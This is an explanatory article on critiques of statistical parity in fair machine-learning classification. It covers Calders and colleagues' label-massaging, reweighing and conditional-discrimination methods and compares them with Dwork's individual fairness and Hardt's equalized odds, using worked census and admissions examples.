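# Critiques of statistical parity in fair classification and Toon Calders' conditional-discrimination work

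## What did Calders' early methods require, and why?

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires that every group of people receive positive decisions at the same rate. If a bank approves 40 per cent of the men who apply for a loan, it must also approve 40 per cent of the women. Toon Calders, a computer scientist then at Eindhoven University of Technology, and his doctoral student Faisal Kamiran were among the first to build this requirement into machine learning, in a series of papers that began in 2009. Within a few years other researchers were arguing that parity is a poor definition of fairness, and mathematical results from 2016 onwards set limits on what any such definition can achieve. Whether that criticism applies to Calders' work depends on what his methods required of a classifier and on the reasons he and his colleagues gave.

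### Labels, classifiers and redlining

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here a positive one ("hire", "lend") and a negative one. A learning algorithm builds it from historical records, each of which lists a person's attributes, such as education, occupation or postal code, and a label, the recorded outcome. The label may be a human decision, such as a manager's rejection of an applicant, or a verifiable event, such as a borrower's default. The algorithm searches for the combination of attributes that best predicts the label. Its success is usually measured by accuracy, the share of new cases in which the prediction matches the label. Past discrimination can distort the labels, a problem called label bias. If past managers favoured men, for example, the labels contain that preference, and a classifier that predicts them well will repeat it.

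Deleting the sensitive attribute, the characteristic (such as sex or ethnicity) on which decisions must not depend, is not enough to prevent discrimination. Custers, Calders and colleagues illustrate this in *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013) with eight invented loan applicants. The four European applicants live in postal codes beginning with 12 and all got their loans; the four Asian applicants live in codes beginning with 10 and were all refused. Without the ethnicity column, an algorithm can still find the rule "approve if the code begins with 12", which gives opposite answers to two applicants who each have ten years' work experience. Discrimination through a stand-in such as the postal code is called redlining, after the red lines that banks once drew on maps around districts where they would not invest. Deleting the postal code too would remove the stand-in,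 but the lender would also lose legitimate information about property prices.

### The measure

Calders and his colleagues reduced the problem to one number:

P(+ | m) − P(+ | f)

Here + is a positive decision, m is the favoured group and f the deprived group (men and women in most of their examples). A value of zero means statistical parity. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, note that they had used this difference throughout their earlier work. That work began with *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009), which proposed changing some of the labels in the training data. Later that year, *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy, 2009) added a method based on weights. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and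 Verwer, 2010) focused on naive Bayes classifiers. It won a Test of Time Award ten years later, which TU Delft announced in *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gathered the data-cleaning methods into a journal article, published online in December 2011 and in print in 2012.

Kamiran and Calders took their measure of discrimination from ordinary statistics. The usual statistical test for whether an employer discriminates against women is based on the difference between the proportion of men hired and the proportion of women hired. Kamiran and Calders conceded that similar arguments would support a ratio or a measure from information theory, but they preferred the difference because its size is easy to interpret.

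The task was to find the most accurate classifier whose difference is zero, subject to two further conditions. The overall share of positive decisions should stay close to the share in the records, because a bank has limited money to lend and a university has limited places. The classifier should also, ideally, not use the sensitive attribute when it decides. The authors found it contradictory to use sex to make decisions independent of sex, and they worried that an organisation might have to answer in court for "reverse discrimination".

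Kamiran and Calders used this measure to quantify redlining. They trained decision trees on four real datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute. On US census data, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex included and 16.65 without it. On German credit records, the gap fell only from 11.09 to 9.32 points, and on data about crime in American communities, from 40.14 to 38.07. Removing the attribute made a large difference only on the 2001 Dutch census, where the gap fell from 34.91 to 17.92 points but was still wide.

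### How the methods close the gap

Massaging, the 2009 method, alters the training labels. Kamiran and Calders work through it on ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got the job, so the gap is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 points. The steps are these:

1. Train a ranker, a classifier that outputs a score instead of a bare yes or no, on the records as they stand. It gives each applicant an estimated probability of being hired.
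2. List the rejected women from the highest score down (40, 2 and 2 per cent) and the hired men from the lowest score up (69, 89, 98 and 98 per cent).
3. Work out how many pairs to change. Promoting one woman and demoting one man narrows the gap by 1/5 + 1/5, so one pair is enough. In general the number of pairs is the gap times the size of each group, divided by the total: 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.
4. Relabel the woman at 40 per cent as hired and the man at 69 per cent as rejected. Each group now has three hires out of five, and the total is still six.
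5. Train an ordinary classifier on the altered records.

The ranker selects people near the decision boundary for relabeling because changing their labels reduces accuracy the least. Kamiran and Calders also thought these people were the most likely to have been helped or harmed by discrimination.

Reweighing leaves every label alone. Each record instead gets a weight that depends on its group s and its label c:

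W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually does. Suppose half of ten applicants are women and six of the ten are hired. Under independence, 30 per cent of the records would be hired women. Only 20 per cent are, so each hired woman counts 1.5 times. A rejected woman counts 0.67 times, a hired man 0.75 times and a rejected man twice. With these weights, both groups have three hires out of five. For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicated some records and dropped others to achieve the same effect. In one version, preferential sampling, they chose the records nearest the decision boundary to duplicate or drop.

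Calders and Sicco Verwer worked on the classifier itself. A naive Bayes classifier counts how common each attribute value is among positive and among negative cases, then multiplies the probabilities as if the attributes were independent within each class. Their first variant shifts the chance of a positive decision for each group. Verwer and Calders explain in the volume by Custers and colleagues that the algorithm lowers the women's threshold or raises the men's in steps of 0.01 until the gap in positive decisions is gone. The second variant trains one model on the men and another on the women, so that neither can learn from the difference between the sexes, and then balances the two in the same way. The third adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination, and estimates it with expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden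 values and refitting the model.

The second variant, the two-model version, did best in their experiments, while the third had trouble converging on a good solution. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, later confirmed that the two-model version performs well. They attributed this to the balancing step, which equalises the classifier's actual decisions and not just the model's internal probabilities. However, adjusting thresholds by group requires using the sensitive attribute when making decisions, which massaging and reweighing avoid.

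### What parity cost on census data

The main test bed was the Census Income dataset, which describes 48,842 people by attributes such as age, education, occupation and working hours. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30 per cent of the men and about 11 per cent of the women do, a gap of 19.45 percentage points. In each round, Kamiran and Calders cleaned only the training data and measured the results on unaltered records.

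An ordinary decision tree had a gap of 16.48 points and an accuracy of 86.05 per cent. After preferential sampling, the gap was 3.32 points and the accuracy 84.3 per cent. The method therefore removed four-fifths of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. That loss is modest, but more significant than it looks, because predicting a low income for everybody already scores about 76 per cent on these data. Kamiran and colleagues reported nearly the same figures for trees that did not use sex at prediction time. They also pointed out that, with all the data-cleaning methods, parity in the training data does not guarantee parity in the trained classifier's decisions, as the remaining 3.32-point gap illustrates.

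The journal article also includes a theorem on how much accuracy is lost by reducing the gap. For a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label, each point off the gap lowers accuracy by 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) points if the overall share of positive decisions stays fixed. A third of the people in the census data are women, so the rate is about 0.44, and closing the whole gap would lower accuracy by some 8.6 points. Real classifiers can lose less than this rate suggests, because they are unsure about the cases near the boundary, and some of the predictions that change there were already wrong.

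### Why equal rates?

These accuracy figures all measure agreement with the recorded labels, but Kamiran and Calders argue for parity mainly on the grounds that those labels can't be trusted. Their main example is an employment bureau that wants to automate the matching of candidates to jobs. Its records count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate, but companies had systematically favoured white men for board positions. "The historical labels only partially represent the task we want to learn," Kamiran and Calders wrote. The bureau wants to learn the part of the companies' interest in a candidate that has nothing to do with sex or race, and the parity constraint is supposed to separate that part from the rest. Kamishima and colleagues likewise hold that requiring decisions to be independent of the sensitive attribute means assuming that the training labels may be unfair.

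Kamiran and Calders still maximised accuracy, though they admitted that insisting on it "may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process. They defended the choice on practical grounds, arguing that any other measure would require an assumption about which people had the wrong label, and would then favour any algorithm that used the same assumption. This is reasonable, but it leaves the accuracy losses hard to interpret, since a classifier that corrects an unjust rejection is counted as making an error.

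Verwer and Calders tried to estimate how much this matters. They applied the threshold method to the census test data and looked at the people who actually had high incomes. The adjusted classifier wrongly gave a low prediction to 17 per cent of these women and 54 per cent of these men, which looks like discrimination against men. They then assumed that bias had affected the labels at random, so that 690 women with a negative label deserved a positive one and 690 men with a positive label deserved a negative one. Under that assumption, the error rates are 53 per cent for women and 54 per cent for men. The figure of 690 is the number that makes the two groups' base rates, their shares of positive labels, equal, not an estimate of how many people were wronged. Parity looks fair here because the calculation assumes that men and women would have had high incomes equally often without discrimination.

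Kamiran and Calders had other motives besides label bias. They describe a second scenario, in which several researchers survey hospital patients with vague questions and one of them diagnoses anxiety more readily than the rest. The "sensitive attribute" is the source of the data, and parity reflects the belief that differences between hospitals come from the people filling in the forms. In a third scenario, the labels are correct, but a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If such support is more common in some ethnic groups, using ethnicity as a proxy will make the bank's predictions better. Doing so is still unlawful, and the case for constraining the classifier is legal and ethical.

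The legal motives fit this last scenario best. Kamiran and Calders cite a March 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers have more accidents. They also cite the US Equal Pay Act of 1963, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984. The Australian act also covers decisions based on a characteristic that generally goes with one sex, so deleting the sex column would not be enough to comply with it. But as Kamiran and Calders describe them, none of the four requires equal rates of positive decisions. The Australian act compares a woman with a man whose circumstances are the same or not materially different, and the Equal Pay Act concerns equal work, while parity does not require the people compared to be alike in either way.

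Calders also helped to identify a limit of the label-bias argument. In the volume by Custers and colleagues, he and Indrė Žliobaitė separate subjective labels, such as a manager's verdict on a candidate, from objective ones, such as whether a customer repaid a loan. They write that only subjective labels can be wrong because of biased decisions. The census experiments differ from the employment bureau case because their labels are objective. Whether someone earns more than $50,000 is a fact about that person, however unjust the labour market. The experiments therefore show that the methods can close a gap with little loss of accuracy, but not whether closing it brings the predictions closer to the right answer.

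At the end of the journal article, the authors themselves call the constraint "too strong" for many cases, because other attributes may acceptably explain part of a gap. By then, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders had begun to correct this in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011).

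## What did Calders and his colleagues correct in 2011?

The 2011 paper was directed at the group's own earlier methods. Žliobaitė and colleagues argued that these methods "tend to overshoot". By forcing equal rates of positive decisions, they also remove differences that have a legitimate cause, which leads to reverse discrimination against the favoured group. In the census data, for example, women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A classifier that gave both sexes the same average salary would pay men less than women for the same hours. (The paper also lists average incomes of $10,900 for women and $30,400 for men. These look like mislabelled percentages, since they match the shares of women and men with high incomes.)

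Statisticians already knew the problem from a famous case at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973 the university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. Department by department, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Žliobaitė and her co-authors wanted a classifier that would keep the part of a gap explained by such choices and remove only the rest.

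### A model of biased decisions

They began with an account of how past decisions became biased. In this account, a decision-maker first scores each candidate objectively, using attributes other than sex. The decision-maker then adds a fixed amount b to a man's score, subtracts b from a woman's, and accepts everyone whose adjusted score passes a threshold. The bias therefore changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, which is also where massaging changes labels. The account also implies that sex and decisions can be correlated both because of b and because men and women differ in the attributes that legitimately enter the score. The earlier methods had treated the whole correlation as an effect of b.

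An explanatory attribute is one that correlates with the sensitive attribute and also gives objective information about the label. Žliobaitė and colleagues assumed that the law or a domain expert specifies which attributes are explanatory. They also assumed that men and women with the same value of the attribute are equally capable, and that the historical data contain no redlining, so all bad discrimination comes directly from the sensitive attribute. The last assumption is strong, because if a university had kept its medical intake small because many women wanted to study medicine, the method would treat the low acceptance rate as a legitimate feature of the programme.

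### Splitting the gap

Their main example is a fictitious university with two programmes, medicine and computer science. It has 1,000 applicants of each sex, and 80 per cent of the women apply for medicine, compared with 20 per cent of the men. Programme is the explanatory attribute. The first two rows below come from the paper.

| Acceptance rates | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men | All women | All men |
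|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Example 2 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| Example 1 with parity imposed | 26% | 14% | 46% | 34% | 30% | 30% |

In Example 1 each programme treats the sexes alike, and the 12-point gap arises only because more women apply to the more selective programme. In Example 2 both programmes also favour men, and the gap is 22 points. To find out how much of it the choice of programme explains, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimated the rate at which each programme would have accepted everyone without bias. They took this corrected rate, C(e), to be the average of the male and female rates for each value e of the explanatory attribute:

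C(e) = [P(+ | e, m) + P(+ | e, f)] / 2

The explainable part of the gap is the difference that would remain if every applicant faced the corrected rate:

D_expl = Σ [P(e | m) − P(e | f)] × C(e)

Here P(e | m) is the share of men with value e, and the sum runs over all values. The total gap, D_all, is the parity measure from the earlier papers, and bad discrimination is whatever is left:

D_all = D_expl + D_bad

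In Example 2 the corrected rates are 20 per cent for medicine and 40 per cent for computer science. D_expl is therefore (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 12 points, and D_bad is 22 − 12 = 10 points. Rearranging the formulas gives a simpler way to read D_bad:

D_bad = Σ ½ [P(e | m) + P(e | f)] × [P(+ | e, m) − P(+ | e, f)]

D_bad is the average gap between men and women who share the same value of the explanatory attribute, weighted by how common that value is, so opposite biases can cancel out. If medicine favoured men by 10 points, computer science favoured women by 10, and the two had equal weight, D_bad would be zero.

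Example 1 illustrates the overshoot, although this calculation is not in the paper. Suppose a method imposes parity by adding 6 points to each of the women's rates and subtracting 6 from each of the men's. Both sexes now have an overall rate of 30 per cent, as the last row of the table shows, so D_all is zero. But each programme, which had been fair, now accepts women at a rate 12 points higher than men's, so D_bad is −12 points.

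Parity can also conceal discrimination. If the applicants in Example 2 swapped preferences, so that 80 per cent of the women chose computer science and 80 per cent of the men chose medicine, the university would accept 31 per cent of the women and 29 per cent of the men, even though both programmes would still favour men by 10 percentage points. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in simulated data.

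### Why the plain average?

Žliobaitė and colleagues averaged the two rates rather than keep each programme's total number of places, because the bias had distorted those totals. In Example 2, medicine accepted 170 of its 1,000 applicants and computer science 430, so keeping the totals would give rates of 17 and 43 per cent. Most applicants for medicine were women, so the bias removed more acceptances than it added. A classifier that learned the 17 per cent rate would treat medicine as more selective than it was, and the discrimination would move from sex to programme, which is redlining. They therefore required a classifier to accept men and women at equal rates within each programme, and those rates to match the corrected ones.

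The bias model explains why the average should be right. In their simulation, test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 70. Applicants for medicine lose 10 points and applicants for computer science gain 10, while men gain 5 points and women lose 5. A woman therefore needs more than 85 to enter medicine and a man more than 75, which gives the rates of 15 and 25 per cent in Example 2. Without the gender bias, both would need more than 80, and the rate would be 20 per cent, the average of the two.

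When scores are unevenly spread, the average of the two groups' acceptance rates only approximates the unbiased rate. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and bias raises men's scores and lowers women's by half a standard deviation. The programme would then accept 15.9 per cent of the men and 2.3 per cent of the women. The average is 9.1 per cent, but the unbiased rate is 6.7 per cent.

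Žliobaitė and colleagues also conceded that the right rule depends on the setting. A fixed threshold suits a bank that lends to every qualified customer. They thought it might be more reasonable to fix the number accepted where applicants compete for a limited number of places, and gave university admission as an example. The average may therefore be the wrong choice for their own illustration. With rates of 17 and 43 per cent, the explainable part of the gap in Example 2 grows from 12 points to 15.6, and bad discrimination shrinks from 10 points to 6.4.

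### Local massaging and the census tests

Local massaging applies the original relabelling method separately to each value of the explanatory attribute, for example to the applicants for each programme. It differs from the original in the number of labels it alters. For each sex, this is the number of people of that sex in the programme multiplied by the difference between their actual rate and the corrected rate. A single classifier then learns from all the altered records.

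In Example 2, the method would promote 40 women and demote 10 men in medicine, and promote 10 women and demote 40 men in computer science. A companion method, local preferential sampling, adapts the earlier resampling method in the same way. Žliobaitė and colleagues also considered training a separate classifier for each programme, but each classifier would have had far fewer training records.

They tested both methods with decision trees on a sample of 15,696 people from the US census data and on 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict whether someone had a high-income occupation. They used each of the other attributes in turn as the explanatory one. The older, global methods overcorrected on the US data, most when marital status was the explanatory attribute and less with age or working hours. On the Dutch data, they overcorrected when education was the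 explanatory attribute. The local methods brought bad discrimination close to zero on the US data, except when local massaging used "relationship" (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife). They worked less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues attributed this to the weaker correlation there between sex and the other attributes, since they had designed the methods for strong correlations. Accuracy fell by at most 5 per cent, measured against the original, biased labels.

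The experiments show that the methods largely achieve their aim once someone has chosen the explanatory attribute, but not that the choice was right. The evidence is also weakest where the overshoot looks largest, because the attribute there is marital status, which few people would accept as a reason for paying women less.

Several attributes may be relevant at once. Splitting the data by every combination of them soon leaves groups too small to compare, and if each person ends up in a separate group, no discrimination is visible. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to sort people into 5 to 16 groups of similar individuals, without using sex, income or the attributes most closely tied to sex. Again, only the global methods overcorrected.

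In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) used the explanatory attributes to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the protected group. They then used these probabilities to reweight the other group so that its attributes had the same distribution as the protected group's. Any remaining gap in decisions points to either discrimination or a relevant attribute the analysis left out.

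### Who chooses the explanatory attribute?

An explanatory attribute and a redlining proxy look the same in the data because both correlate with the sensitive attribute and help predict the label. Žliobaitė and colleagues accepted that the two cannot be distinguished statistically and left the decision to the law or to domain experts. That decision can greatly change how much of a gap counts as explained. In the US data, race explained none of the income gap between men and women, while "relationship" explained a large part of it, mainly because "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. They left it to lawyers to decide whether "relationship" was acceptable. In *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013), Kamiran and Žliobaitė gave marital status as an example of a discriminatory factor and education as an example of an explanatory one.

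Working hours are a harder case. Žliobaitė and colleagues considered them a "perfectly valid" reason for a difference in income, and people who work fewer hours do usually earn less. But the data do not record why women work fewer hours. If employers offer full-time posts to men first, conditioning on hours makes the effect of that practice look explainable. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) cites part-time work as a known proxy of the kind that European courts recognise. Education raises the same difficulty wherever girls or ethnic minorities have had worse schooling. The 2011 paper avoids these cases by assuming that the historical data contain no redlining, but it has no test for that assumption.

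Later researchers have made the same criticism in general terms. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, point out that conditioning on an attribute allows the decision rule to discriminate by that attribute. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, calls the choice of conditioning variables "a very sensitive issue" and, like Žliobaitė and colleagues, recommends leaving it to domain experts or lawyers. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) repeats the warning that these variables can encode historical unfairness, and adds that the mathematics cannot justify the choice. As a partial safeguard, Qureshi and colleagues discard any variable that nearly duplicates group membership, for example one with a correlation above 95 per cent. That would remove only the most obvious proxies and would easily let working hours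 through, and a domain expert would still make the final selection.

Some fields have tried to settle the question by definition. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes the US Institute of Medicine's 2002 definition of racial disparities in health care, which excludes differences in the quality of care that are due to factors such as clinical need or patients' preferences. The paper also notes that much empirical research leaves such judgements implicit.

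European discrimination law sets a stricter test for an explanation than the 2011 definition does, so an attribute can predict the label well and still fail as a justification. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues explain in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) that a rule putting a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. Whoever defends the rule bears the burden of proof. For example, an employer who requires a certain level of education must show that the job needs it and that no less discriminatory requirement would do.

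### From training method to legal evidence

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders developed the 2011 paper into a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), which also covers several explanatory attributes. Its claim is slightly more modest. It says the new techniques remove "almost exclusively" the undesirable discrimination, where the 2011 paper said "exactly". But it also calls the unexplained part "illegal" instead of "bad", and a statistical measure can't establish that discrimination is illegal.

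Wachter and colleagues, who revived the idea for a legal audience, were more careful on this point. They credit the journal article with first proposing the measure, which they call conditional demographic disparity, but note that statisticians had used the same approach since the Berkeley study. In their version, there is a disparity if, among people who share certain attributes, a group such as women makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted. In data from six Berkeley departments, women were 46 per cent of rejected applicants and 32 per cent of admitted ones. After averaging across departments, weighted by the number of applicants, women were 40 per cent of those rejected and 42 per cent of those admitted, so the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

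Calders' group had built the idea into the training of classifiers, while Wachter and colleagues wanted to use it as evidence for courts and regulators. In their view, EU law deliberately leaves judges to decide, case by case, which factors to condition on and how much disparity is too much. They wrote that the measure "cannot assess whether illegal disparity has occurred". They also warned against searching through every combination of attributes, because some would show a disparity by chance.

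Their measure omits half of the 2011 requirement, since it compares groups only within each value of the explanatory attribute and does not check the acceptance rates themselves. Suppose the university in Example 2 accepted 17 per cent of all applicants for medicine and 43 per cent of all applicants for computer science. Conditional demographic disparity would be zero, but the overall gap between men and women would be 15.6 points, 3.6 more than under the corrected rates. This excess is the redlining that Žliobaitė and colleagues had tried to prevent. The statistic would not prompt a court to ask why medicine was so selective, though the court could still ask.

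Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues found the measure difficult to apply without legal guidance. They trained classifiers under a parity constraint on three datasets and evaluated the results with both plain and conditional measures. They used prior convictions as the explanatory attribute for predicting reoffending, education for income, and grades for law school admission. They called these choices arbitrary because they had no access to suitable experts. The constraint performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and the justification offered.

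*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) suggests that conditional parity works best when people's claims depend on exactly one measurable attribute, as a mortgage application might depend on income. Dating apps are not like this. Using popularity with other users as the explanatory attribute would carry those users' prejudices into the ranking, and the paper rejects users' racism as a reason to show a non-white person's profile less often.

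Plain parity also still has a role in legal practice. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) finds that the EU's broad idea of non-discrimination is close to parity in spirit, although the law does not require parity across all of a model's outputs. The Dutch national human rights institute has a framework for assessing organisations that use profiling to select people for closer investigation. The framework requires checking whether groups are selected in proportion to their numbers, which *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves is equivalent to statistical parity. If such a check shows an unequal result, the organisation can still try to justify the difference under EU rules on indirect discrimination.

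## Why did Dwork's and Hardt's groups reject parity, and do their objections reach Calders?

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave examples in which parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, and her four co-authors posted the paper online in April 2011 and presented it in January 2012. They cite nothing by Calders, so they were criticizing parity in general rather than his methods.

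Kamiran and Calders wrote for organisations that want to learn from discriminatory records without repeating the discrimination, whereas Dwork and colleagues distrusted the organisation itself. Dwork's group began with a *Wall Street Journal* report on a credit card company that used a tracking network's data to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. They wanted a guarantee of fairness that would hold whatever such a company (the "vendor") knew or intended. Parity can help an honest employer correct a bias, but it doesn't provide that guarantee, because a hostile employer can treat it as a quota and fill it with as little effort as possible.

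### Three ways to meet parity unfairly

In one of their examples, the self-fulfilling prophecy, an employer deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to argue later that hiring from that minority is a waste. In a milder version, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but not that it invites the best ones.

Calders' measure cannot detect this because it only counts positive decisions, but his methods don't do it. Massaging promotes the rejected people whom the ranker scores highest, rather than the least qualified. Maximising accuracy has the same effect. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) describes earlier results showing that the most accurate classifiers under parity set a threshold for each group and accept everyone above it.

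The "reduced utility" example is harder to answer. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented students into finance, while the majority does the opposite. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits will look for finance graduates. It may hire equal shares of both groups and still choose the less talented members of the minority. Dwork and colleagues attribute this error to ignoring group membership.

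Massaging could make this mistake. Its ranker learns from both groups' records together, and if most past hires came from the majority, it may rank the minority's finance graduates above its engineers. Kamiran and Calders also preferred a final classifier that does not use the sensitive attribute, and such a classifier could not apply different criteria to the two groups. Calders and Verwer's two-model naive Bayes does better because it learns separately what predicts success in each group.

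Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subgroups. An advertiser might put everyone with AIDS into one category, add enough HIV-negative people that the category holds the same proportion of them as of HIV-positive people, and refuse to deal with anyone in it. The advertiser would then refuse HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at equal rates.

Conditioning on an explanatory attribute protects only the subgroups that the attribute defines. Suppose the fictitious university in the 2011 paper accepts 20 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the 800 women who apply for medicine. If half of these women have children, the university could reject all the mothers and accept 40 per cent of the other women, and bad discrimination would still be zero. Adding parenthood as an explanatory attribute would reveal the difference between mothers and fathers,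 but someone would first have to suspect that parenthood mattered.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead: people who are similar for the task should receive similar treatment. Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x), and must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly treatment may change from one person to another:

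D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people for the task, and D is the distance between their outcome distributions. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of D, the condition means that two people's chances of a yes can differ by at most d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 50 and 70 per cent. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so the vendor also supplies a loss function. A linear program then finds the classifier that meets the condition with the lowest expected loss.

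Individual fairness guarantees parity only if the groups are similar, as measured by the earthmover distance. This is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. When no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest parity gap that the Lipschitz condition allows equals the earthmover distance.

In one of their examples, a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority have low credit scores. If people in the same credit band are at distance 0 and people in different bands at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the two groups is 0.8. A lender could therefore show its better offer to 90 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority without violating individual fairness.

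Dwork and colleagues did not simply accept this result, because a hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting message and drive away most of the minority while losing few majority customers. But a lender that had to satisfy both parity and the full Lipschitz condition would have to treat nearly everyone alike, whatever their credit.

Dwork's group's solution, "fair affirmative action", keeps parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups. It matches each minority member with a weighted mix of majority members. The weights spread the minority's matches evenly across the majority and keep the total distance between matched people as small as possible. Each minority member then receives the weighted average of their matches' treatment. Parity holds to within a chosen margin, and similar people within each group still receive similar treatment.

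Their reasons come close to Calders' own. Comparisons between groups may be less reliable than comparisons within them, and the metric may miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. Kamiran and Calders distrusted historical labels on similar grounds, and massaging also chooses people by their rank within their own group. The main difference is that massaging does not guarantee that two similar women will have similar chances.

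Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, studied the adjustment of a model's predictions that achieves parity with the smallest squared error. Under mild assumptions, this adjustment violates a Lipschitz condition unless the predictions already satisfied parity, because two people from different groups with the same original prediction have to receive different adjusted ones. A looser form of individual fairness can still hold. However, the Lipschitz condition here defines similarity by the original predictions. If biased labels have lowered the women's predictions, a man and a woman with the same prediction are not really alike, and giving them different adjusted predictions may correct the bias.

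### Who decides which people are similar?

Individual fairness depends on the metric d, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying its availability is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Žliobaitė and colleagues likewise left the choice of explanatory attribute to the law or domain experts, and wrote that "there is no objective truth" about which attribute is most reasonable.

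A metric requires much more information than the 2011 method, which needs only the name of a column in the data. For 2,000 university applicants, a metric must specify the distance between almost two million pairs. Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could estimate distances within a group but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. They left open how few questions an expert panel would have to answer. They also pointed to metrics already in use, such as credit scores and the formulas that combine grades and test scores for college admission. Like an explanatory attribute, these metrics may reflect past discrimination.

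*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* treats the two approaches as versions of one idea, one defining similarity by a shared attribute and the other by a metric. But conditional parity gives individuals a weaker guarantee. If a metric put all applicants for medicine at distance zero, each would need the same chance of admission, so the university would have to hold a lottery. Under the 2011 rule, it can choose by test score as long as it accepts men and women at the same rate.

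### Equalized odds

Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, later helped design a criterion that needs no metric. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites Calders' 2009 paper with Kamiran and Pechenizkiy as one of several that use parity. It does not cite the 2011 paper on conditional discrimination, in which Calders' group had already criticised the parity requirement.

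Hardt's group made two objections to parity. The first, which they credit to Dwork's group, is that parity does not ensure fairness, because a lender could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another at the same rate. They added that this can happen without malice when there is little training data on one group. That point affects Calders' massaging, since a ranker trained on few examples of successful women may rank the rejected women badly.

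Their second objection is that parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ. If men repay their loans more often than women, a bank that lends to exactly those who will repay violates parity. Kamiran and Calders had already calculated how much accuracy a perfect classifier loses by moving towards parity, so both sides accepted this fact but disagreed about whether it counts against parity. Hardt and colleagues thought a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it represents what actually happened.

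Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the following for both values of the label Y:

P(+ | m, Y) = P(+ | f, Y)

Among people with a positive label, men and women must be accepted at the same rate (equal true positive rates), and the same applies among people with a negative label (equal false positive rates). A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the positive label, so people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. A perfect predictor satisfies both versions.

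Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. For equal opportunity, they choose a score threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. For equalized odds, one threshold per group may not be enough, so they use two and decide at random for people whose scores fall between them. Like Calders and Verwer's thresholds, this method requires the sensitive attribute at decision time.

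Hardt's group compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. A person counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The group imagined a lender that profits from lending to people with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting.

| Lending rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
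|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Acceptance rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Acceptance rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
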